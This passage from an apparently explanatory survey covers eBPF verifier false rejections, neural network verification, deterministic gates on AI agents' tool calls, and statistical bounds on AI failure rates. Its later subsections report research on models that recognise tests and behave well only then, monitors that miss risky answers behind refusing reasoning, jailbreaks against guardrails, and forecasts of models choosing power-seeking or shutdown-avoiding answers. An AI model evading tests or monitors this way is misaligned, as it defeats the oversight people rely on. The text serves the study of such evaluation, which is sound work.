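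With this method, Sun verified 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the existing verifier had rejected. Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, asked why Sun's public collection held about 1,500 files rather than 512, and said many of the failures looked alike. Sun replied that he had found the false rejections by compiling the same source programs with different compiler settings, which produced 1,588 files. He then removed files that the verifier had analyzed in the same way as others, judging by the instruction and state counts in its log.

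The 512 programs therefore include many variants of the same source code, and Sun acknowledges that many were rejected for similar reasons. The result shows that a proof can repair most of the false rejections in this collection. It doesn't show that a proof would repair 79% of the false rejections developers encounter, or how common false rejections are.

#### What developers do after a rejection

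Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports of rejected programs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's test suite. They reproduced 235 of the rejections on a recent kernel. In 191 cases, the eventual fix changed the program's source code, and they classify these as program bugs. The other 44 programs, or 19%, had correct source code. Developers fixed 18 of these by changing how the code was compiled and 14 by changing the system it ran on. The remaining 12 required a change to the verifier.

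The 19% is not a false-positive rate for everyday use, because people mostly report rejections that puzzle them and test suites include programs that are meant to fail. It may also be too low for this sample, because developers often get past a false rejection by rewriting safe code, such as by adding a redundant check that the verifier can recognise. Some of the 191 programs may therefore have been safe as well.

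Rewriting is harder because the verifier reports where its analysis stopped, not where it lost the information it needed. Zheng and colleagues found that a single error message could come from nine different kinds of mistake. Their tool, bpfix, reads the verifier's log and points to the instruction where the verifier lost that information.

They then tested whether language models could repair rejected programs, counting a repair only if the new program passed both the verifier and tests of its intended behavior. Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 programs at the first attempt when given the verifier's log, and 38 when given bpfix's explanation instead. So how much trouble a false positive causes depends partly on how well the checker explains it, for AI programmers as well as human ones.

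#### When the verifier itself is wrong

Soundness depends on the checker's own code being correct, and the eBPF verifier has had serious bugs. Two of them, CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490, were in its rules for 32-bit arithmetic. The range that the verifier recorded for a register could leave out the register's actual value, which violates the condition that makes abstract interpretation sound. The verifier would then accept an attacker's program that could use the register to read and write kernel memory outside the permitted areas.

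To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already checked an equivalent situation. A third bug, CVE-2023-2163, was a mistake in the test for equivalence that made the verifier skip some unsafe paths.

These were false negatives in a checker designed to have none. The lesson for builders is to keep the code that the guarantee depends on small and to test it separately. This makes Sun's proof checker attractive, because it applies about 50 independent rules that a reviewer can check one at a time. But its 5,000 lines would also run in the kernel, and a mistake in them could let a dangerous program through.

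### Why some safe programs are always left out

Better analysis lets a checker accept more safe programs, but a sound checker always rejects infinitely many. As the previous section explained, if it rejected only finitely many, someone could add them by hand, and the checker would then accept every safe program and no unsafe ones, which is impossible.

The argument applies to type systems, the eBPF verifier with its limits on program size removed, proof-carrying code, and even a checker that spends unlimited time looking for a proof.

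The argument doesn't establish how often a checker rejects a program that somebody wants to run. Pérez-Acle's exhaustive test of small models, described earlier, gives an idea of how many safe models very crude checkers reject. A checker that accepts only models without the forbidden action still accepted just under half of the safe models with five states. For secrecy, a checker that accepts only models that never publish anything did worse, accepting 35.3% of the safe models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. For the rule "always answer eventually", a checker that accepts only models without loops accepted exactly the models that satisfy the rule.

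An exact decider exists for models this small, so these losses come from crude checkers, not from undecidability. The figures also weight every possible model equally, whereas programmers write only a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of possible programs. In practice, the checker needs to admit the programs in the must-admit set, and it can do that while rejecting infinitely many others.

### Proving properties of neural networks

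A trained neural network is also a program. A standard feedforward network has no loops, so a checker can work through it one layer at a time, computing bounds on the values each layer can produce. This method is called bound propagation. The checker usually tries to prove that the output meets some condition for every input in a given region.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is a + b. The developer wants a proof that the output never exceeds 1.5. In fact it never exceeds 1, because at least one neuron always outputs 0. But interval analysis gives both a and b the interval [0, 1], so it can show only that the output is at most 2.

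Linear bounds are tight enough to prove the property. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the checker adds these bounds, x cancels, leaving an upper limit of 1. As in the x − x example, the result is tighter because the checker tracks how both values depend on x.

In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose. A complete solver splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. In the example, if x is at least 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, and the other case is similar. The network is linear within each case, so it is easy to analyse. Given enough time, a complete solver always proves the property or finds an input that violates it, so it is an exact decider for these networks. But if 50 neurons could have inputs of either sign, there may be 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Leading tools discard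 most of them early because the bounds already settle them.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on every network. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether any true-or-false values for A, B, C and so on satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this condition fails exactly when A + (1 − B) + C is 0. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − [A + (1 − B) + C]) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron per condition, and two more per variable to detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the totals for both groups of neurons 0. A fast solver for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody knows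 how to do that.

#### What the tools can verify

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, compares these tools every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems. They include these:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
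|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets a condition for given ranges of five inputs |
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the right class |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction changes as expected when sensor readings shift |
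| Classifies photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

Even the largest of these networks has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion. Most of the properties also concern only small changes to particular inputs. A proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every slight variation of an image doesn't show that the answer is correct, or that the classifier is reliable on other images.

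Another gap is that the sentence classifier's proof covers only the small network that classifies lists of numbers, not the separate language model that turns sentences into those lists. If a reworded sentence produces numbers outside the region that the tool checked, the proof doesn't apply to it.

The competition's scoring discourages unsound verdicts. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time scores 0, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. One team with its own tool in the competition proposed a set of problems in which none of the properties holds, and deliberately made some of the violations hard to find. A tool that reports a proof for any of these problems probably has a bug.

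*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) shows how sound tools can fail to prove properties that hold. In one set of 72 problems, six of the eight tools solved them all, proving the property in 64 cases and finding a violation in the other 8. The remaining two tools also found all 8 violations and gave no wrong answers, but one failed to prove 11 of the 64 properties that held, and the other failed to prove 15. If a user rejected whatever a tool did not prove, those failures would be false positives.

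VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion competition in which a network controls a physical system, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Many safety questions involve this kind of feedback. For instance, whether a car keeps its distance depends both on the network and on how the car and the traffic respond to each steering command.

### Gates on an agent's tool calls

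No one can currently prove much about what a large language model will output, but developers can check the actions it attempts. A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or changing a booking. A gate is a conventional program that inspects each tool call and allows or blocks it, so nobody has to verify the model.

Ray's theorem, described in the previous section, sets out which policies a gate can enforce. Ray also shows that the language for writing policies should be limited. If the language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy is non-trivial. An algorithm can decide this if the counters only go up, as they do for spending caps.

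*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the conditions for such a gate to be sound. The gate must check every call, apply its rules correctly, and not rely on a language model. Under these conditions, no text from the agent's model can cause a forbidden call to run, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that lose this guarantee when they crash while checking a call. The system then lets the call through, so that bugs in the gate don't block legitimate work. That may be reasonable for a customer-service agent, but the gate is not sound, because anyone who can make it crash can get past it. A conservative gate has to block any call it crashes on.

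Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose a method for writing the rules. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues.

The method starts with the people affected and what they could lose, such as the user's privacy. The developers derive a requirement from each loss, then a rule about tool calls from each requirement. Here the rule is that no email may contain event details that are private to someone other than the recipient. Enforcing this rule requires tools to label the data they return as private or public. The system then blocks some flows of data, requires or allows others, and asks the user to confirm the uncertain ones.

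Labels are imprecise in the same way as abstract interpretation. Once private data enters the model's context, it could influence anything the model writes afterwards. A gate that relies only on labels must treat every later email as possibly private, including one that says only "the meeting is now at 3". Doshi and colleagues mention the most conservative version, which blocks all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. That version is sound but would make this agent nearly useless. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, so there is less private data to leak.

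Their second rule requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event. A gate can block other actions until the agent sends the emails, but it can't make the agent send them. To guarantee that attendees hear about the change, the system would have to send the emails itself or combine the change and the notification into a single action.

Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their design with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length for violations. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the gate itself, so this is evidence only about the design, and longer sequences could still contain a violation. The guarantee would also depend on correct labels, which developers can't assume when the tools come from strangers.

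*NOMOS* (2026) reports measurements from a working gate whose rules come from a written policy. In an airline booking test with a Llama model as the agent, 359 of 413 state-changing calls (86.9%) broke the policy without the gate. With the gate, 2 of 28 did (7.1%), according to a separate hand-written checker. Those two violations show that the gate did not fully capture the policy. The gate also refused 250 attempts, and the agent completed only those 28 changes in 250 runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent doing less. With only 28 calls, the true violation rate with the gate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 23%.

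Gates work best when each tool does one narrow thing. If a tool runs arbitrary Python, a gate that receives only the call `run_python(code)` has to determine what the code will do, and Rice's theorem applies again. The developer then needs a conservative checker for the code, or a sandbox that limits what the code can access.

### Can anyone specify the harms that matter?

All these checkers prove that a system obeys a precisely stated rule. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI systems. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI's effects will meet the specification. Ray treats the recent work on gates for agents as attempts to carry out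 this programme.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious harms happen in the physical world. He points out that engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

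Dickson argues that nobody can write the world model or the specification for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Misinformation may be harder still, because a true statement can mislead people in the wrong context, and whoever writes the specification can't know where people will encounter a chatbot's answer.

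One commenter on Dickson's essay replies that he replaced the actual proposals with much more ambitious ones. Not all advocates of provable safety want to prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless. Their examples include synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Advocates also point out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, and so don't need a method that works on every existing system.

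This reply works for the narrow examples. "Never synthesise a sequence on this list" is a precise rule, and a machine can check it by comparing texts. But a machine that follows the rule would still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Similarly, a program proven never to misuse its own memory could still send ordinary-looking requests that trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server.

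Another possible reply is that a specification doesn't have to match harm exactly. A sound checker only needs a set that contains everything harmful, and that set may contain harmless things too. A synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't need a theory of disease, provided that someone has good grounds for approving each sequence. But it refuses every new sequence, including those for new medicines. That may be acceptable for a system with a narrow job. For a general assistant that people want to use for research, business and persuasion, any set that certainly contains all the harmful actions would probably contain most of the useful ones too. So Dickson's objection is strongest against proofs about general-purpose systems, and much weaker against proofs about the tools and infrastructure those systems use.

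Max Tegmark is more optimistic. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a small neural network has learned and rewrites it as a Python program. The method then proves the program correct in Dafny, a language designed for verification. In his example, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not only those in the training data. Developers could then run the verified program instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, and Dickson says the important cases lack one.

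The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that developers who limited themselves to verified software would fall behind those who built generally capable AI.

Tegmark also suggests a weaker standard than proof. He argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative bound on its risk, as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. Drug regulators get these bounds from trials, which measure how often patients in a sample are harmed.

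## Testing one system by sampling, with a stated error bound

Developers can test a program or an AI system much as a trial tests a drug, by running it many times and counting the failures. They don't need to read its code, but they do need to be able to recognise a failure. The tests show roughly how often the system fails, but they can't prove that it never will.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

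A test can involve randomness in three ways: the detector can make random choices as it runs, the tester can draw inputs at random, or the tester can draw whole programs at random and average the detector's errors over them. A claim that the detector is right 99% of the time means something different in each case.

Letting a classifier toss coins does not by itself get around Rice's theorem. As the first section explained, Pérez-Acle shows that a classifier that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program would yield an exact decider, so no such classifier exists. The decider would simulate the classifier on longer and longer sequences of tosses until more than half of them lead to the same verdict. The share of sequences that lead to the right verdict approaches at least 2/3, so it eventually passes 1/2, while the share that lead to the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3. The simulation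 therefore always ends with the right verdict. The same argument works for any success probability above 1/2. It fails at exactly 1/2, which a classifier can achieve by ignoring the program and tossing one coin.

In this section, the system is fixed, and only its inputs and any random choices it makes vary from trial to trial. A later section covers errors averaged over random programs.

### What a run of clean trials shows

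Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The system passes each trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If (1 − p)^n is at most δ, a system with failure rate p or higher passes all n trials with probability at most δ. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can then claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below p.

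Because (1 − p)^n is always less than e^(−pn), it is enough to run

n = ln(1/δ) / p

trials. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about three divided by the rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
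| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 10 |

A widely used product could fail almost 10,000 times a day and still complete 3,000 trials without a failure. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of trials needed for a 0.1% bound only from about 3,000 to 6,900, while dividing the bound by ten always multiplies the trials by ten.

The 95% is how often the test rejects a system that fails 0.1% of the time, not the probability that a given system is safe. If 20 companies each submitted such a system, about one would pass by luck. The same thing happens when one company tests 20 versions and releases whichever one passes. To allow for this, the company can divide δ by 20, which raises the requirement from about 3,000 clean trials to about 6,000 for each version.

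### Counting failures and stopping early

If some trials fail, testers usually use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ. With no failures, this gives the formula above. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 17,000 if ten fail.

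Published intervals often have a lower limit too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) splits the permitted error equally between the two limits, so each has δ/2. Putting the upper limit at 0.1% then takes about 3,700 clean trials, instead of the 3,000 needed for an upper limit alone. Anyone comparing two certificates therefore needs to know whether each one uses one limit or two.

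The error bound also depends on which cases count as trials. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson limit to a guardrail, a language model that screens inputs for attacks. The failures are missed attacks, so only the attacks in the test set count as trials. A test set of 10,000 examples, including 300 attacks, supports at best a 1% bound on the rate of missed attacks.

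Testers often want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear, but this can invalidate the error bound. Suppose a tester restarts the count after each failure and stops after 3,000 clean trials in a row. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and it will eventually pass if the tester keeps restarting.

A sequential test avoids the problem by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to accept systems that fail 0.01% of the time and reject those that fail 0.1% of the time, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9991. The tester rejects the system if the score reaches 19 and accepts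 it if the score falls to 1/19.

The test rejects any system that fails twice in the first 1,800 trials, so it rarely takes more than a few hundred trials to reject one that fails 1% of the time. It accepts a system with no failures after about 3,270 trials. No stopping rule can accept good systems much sooner, because a rule that accepted after noticeably fewer than 3,000 clean trials would pass a system with a 0.1% failure rate more than 5% of the time.

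### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel it would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing software cannot establish failure rates this low.

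Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They calculated that if someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for t hours without failing, the chance it will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%. They also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process and the record of similar products, and found that it couldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

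One reply relies on redundancy. If two programs each fail on one input in 30,000, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on about one in a billion, so it becomes feasible to test each program separately. But the failures may well be related. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. The same problem may arise when one language model checks another, since both were probably trained on much of the same text.

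Littlewood and John Rushby offered a more promising reply in 2012. Inspection or proof can give people reason to think that a simple program has no faults at all. Suppose a complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and its simple backup has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplying these figures gives a valid upper limit of one in 10 million on the chance that both fail on a given demand, without assuming that their failures are unrelated. This approach suits the gates of the previous section because developers can estimate the model's failure rate by sampling and use analysis to argue that the gate has no faults, though they still have to justify a figure such as 1 in 1,000.

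Language models are also much quicker to test than aircraft, because a trial may take only seconds and thousands can run at once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models, or about 3.1 million answers per model. So a university group can run enough trials for a one-in-a-million bound if the answers are short. If each trial is an hour-long agent task, 3 million trials would take about 340 years of running time. Running many copies at once would shorten this, but someone would have to pay for them and check the results.

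### Estimating rates too rare to sample

Some methods estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to occur naturally. The most common is importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 5,000 attempts, and a version altered to be less safe gives it once in five. The tester samples from the altered version and counts each appearance of the answer as 0.001 of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total divided by the number of samples equals, on average, the original model's failure rate, provided that the altered version can produce every harmful answer the original can.

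In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem for small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds and asked how often a particular token was the model's top choice. They chose tokens whose rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

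In tests, importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, was more accurate than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. One of the extrapolation methods splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

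Searching can miss inputs that exist, though. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating hashes as random. A dangerous behaviour with a well-hidden trigger might be similar, in which case the search would find nothing and the estimated rate would be zero.

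This happened often when Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the search methods frequently returned zero, while the method that recombines activations gave estimates that were too high. They propose an alternative that reaches a rare event in stages, just as a one-in-100-million chance can be estimated as eight successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token, and a few were far too low. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. None of these methods gives a confidence bound, so a low estimate is much weaker evidence than a clean sample of the right size.

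Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. To create the less safe version, they added a vector to the model's activations that made refusals less likely. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

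When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the harmful requests. With ordinary sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

#### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tried yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce the bad behaviour. They measure this probability for each test query, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to the size of the deployment.

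The trend they rely on comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Here is an invented example:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros halves. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would have seen no failures, but could have extended the pattern to predict serious trouble at 100,000.

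Jones and colleagues tested this with up to 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not only the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

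The forecasts were also accurate for some behaviour that no attacker had asked for. Jones and colleagues generated system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst prompt, to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On average, the forecast probability was within 0.05 of the true one. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act.

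They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions of queries. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion assumes the pattern continues for three more orders of magnitude.

### Certificates for language models

Several recent projects try to compute guaranteed bounds for language models, not just estimates. Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They calculate a lower limit directly from the model's token probabilities, because when harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling usually finds none and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is zero.

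The method treats all possible answers as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Suppose the first three tokens of an answer already count as harmful, and the model generates them with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Every continuation then counts as harmful too, so the total probability of harm is at least 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.001. The method adds up the probabilities of such branches, using the model's activations to decide where to search first. A bad choice wastes time, but the lower bound stays valid because any missed branches could only add to the total. If the judge of harm is reliable, the bound holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. But the method can't show that a model is safe, because a low total may mean that the search missed harmful branches.

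*BEAVER* (2025) combines deterministic and statistical guarantees. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of an acceptable answer and labels the prompt safe, risky or open. It then uses 300 prompts and the Clopper-Pearson formula to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole population. The upper limit covers only prompts that it would label risky. Open prompts might be just as bad, so the true share of dangerous prompts could be much higher than this limit.

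*BEAVER* also examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. It looks for cases where the reasoning ends in a decision to refuse, but a risky answer is still likely. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss these cases.

The bounds are often loose. *Lumos* (2025) reports limits for the safe behaviour of two small models on ten prompts, with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (texts designed to get past a model's safety training) for each. For Qwen3-4B, even the prompts with the best results had a guaranteed safe share of only 79%, so a failure rate of 21% could not be ruled out. Fifty trials can't support a much tighter bound, since even the zero-failure formula would give 6% at best. On three prompts, though, the certified upper limit on Qwen's safe share was 21%, so 50 trials were enough to show that the model was unsafe on those prompts.

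*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies certificates for models that may decline to answer, which the next section explains. It tested 716 combinations of model, task and settings. At strict error targets, three different statistical bounds certified only 51, 72 and 80 of them. With the first bound, 47 of the 51 certificates were for producing JSON, a structured data format. There were almost no certificates for extracting names, answering questions or classifying text at error targets of 10% or less. A better bound helps a little, but no valid bound can regularly certify a model whose error rate is above the target.

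In the same study, 3 of 89 certificates (about 3%) were wrong at a setting that allowed up to 20% to be wrong. That is reassuring, but the test data came from the same source as the data used to produce the certificates, so the error rate could be different on data from other sources.

### How the assumptions fail

All the sampling bounds above assume that the trials are independent, the system doesn't change, deployment inputs come from the same source as test inputs, and the tester recognises every failure.

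If a tester writes 30 prompts and collects 100 answers to each, the 3,000 answers are not independent, because they come from only 30 prompts. If every answer is clean, the tester has good evidence about those 30 prompts but can conclude only that fewer than 10% of all prompts are bad. The rate of harmful answers can vary widely even between rewordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%.

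The system can change without anyone retraining it. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound measured at one temperature does not cover the other, or a new system prompt, tool or model version.

Deployment inputs differ most from test inputs when someone is attacking the system. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* states the assumption that its malicious test examples are independent random samples of the attacks the guardrail will face. Real attackers look for an input that works and then send it repeatedly, so even if only one test input in a million gets through, an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. Inputs can also differ without an attacker. A program that wipes the disk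 on 1 January 2030 will pass any number of trials before then, because the date is part of its input.

Judges also miss failures. If a judge detects only 80% of them, a run with no detected failures that seems to bound the failure rate at 0.1% really bounds it at 0.125%. This is easy to correct if the judge misses failures at random, but impossible if it never recognises one kind of failure, because no number of trials will reveal that kind. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that their judge doesn't detect.

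Judges also wrongly flag harmless answers, which matters most when real failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. These errors may therefore account for some of the rise from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but how much depends on the judge's actual error rate.

#### Systems that recognise tests

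The most serious problem is a system that can detect when it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model checks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Such a model could pass 3 million trials and fail on its first day of use. The error bound would be calculated correctly, but it would apply only to the model's behavior under test.

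Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but this ability makes it hard to defend the assumption that test and deployment inputs are interchangeable.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs so broad that every possible deployment input has at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that no harmless model could meet it by accident. Inputs that look exactly like real use might be extremely rare in such a distribution, so the tester would need one of the rare-event methods above. No one has yet shown that those methods can produce this estimate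 for anything close to a modern model.

Testers can also make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real users' requests. This works for conversations, but it is much harder for the most important cases, such as whether an agent would misuse control of a power grid, because testers can't risk giving it control of a real one.

### Agarwal's statistical barrier

Agarwal argues that the limits of testing apply to every practical checker. Besides the hardness results described in the first section, her paper presents a "statistical barrier", the claim that no fast checker can be both sound and complete. She reasons that a fast checker can examine only finitely many inputs, and that for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. The checker must give both the same verdict, so it either accepts a misaligned system or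 rejects an aligned one.

This is correct for a checker that can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. If the rule covers every input and the system could be any program, the result is even worse than Agarwal states, because a sound checker of this kind must reject everything. Suppose it accepts a good program after some list of queries. Someone can write a second program that copies the first on those queries and does harm on all others, and the checker will accept that one too. A tester who has only queries should therefore claim a bound on the failure rate, not the absence of failures.

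But Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read the system's parameters. This makes a big difference in her own example, where each system has one parameter, θ, and takes a number x between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, that is, if θ is at most 0.05.

Agarwal compares an aligned system, with θ = 0.04, to an unaligned one, with θ = 0.06. Their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so queries outside that interval can't distinguish them. A checker that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 needs no queries, takes one step, and is right about every system in the family. It is therefore sound, complete and fast, which contradicts the theorem.

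Even a checker limited to queries has a good chance of telling the two systems apart here, because their outputs differ at x = 0.05 and the checker, not its opponent, chooses the inputs. If it chose them at random, 150 queries would include at least one from the critical interval with 95% probability, by the same formula used for clean trials.

Agarwal also tried to prove that a trained network with 32 hidden neurons outputs at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Interval analysis, the method from the previous section, proved this for parts covering up to 49% of the region but not for parts covering 64% or more. She presents this as confirmation of the barrier, but interval analysis doesn't rely on queries, since it reads the network's weights and covers all the inputs in a region at once. Intervals may be too imprecise to prove the property, or the property may be false, as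 the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. A complete solver could probably determine whether the property holds for a network this small.

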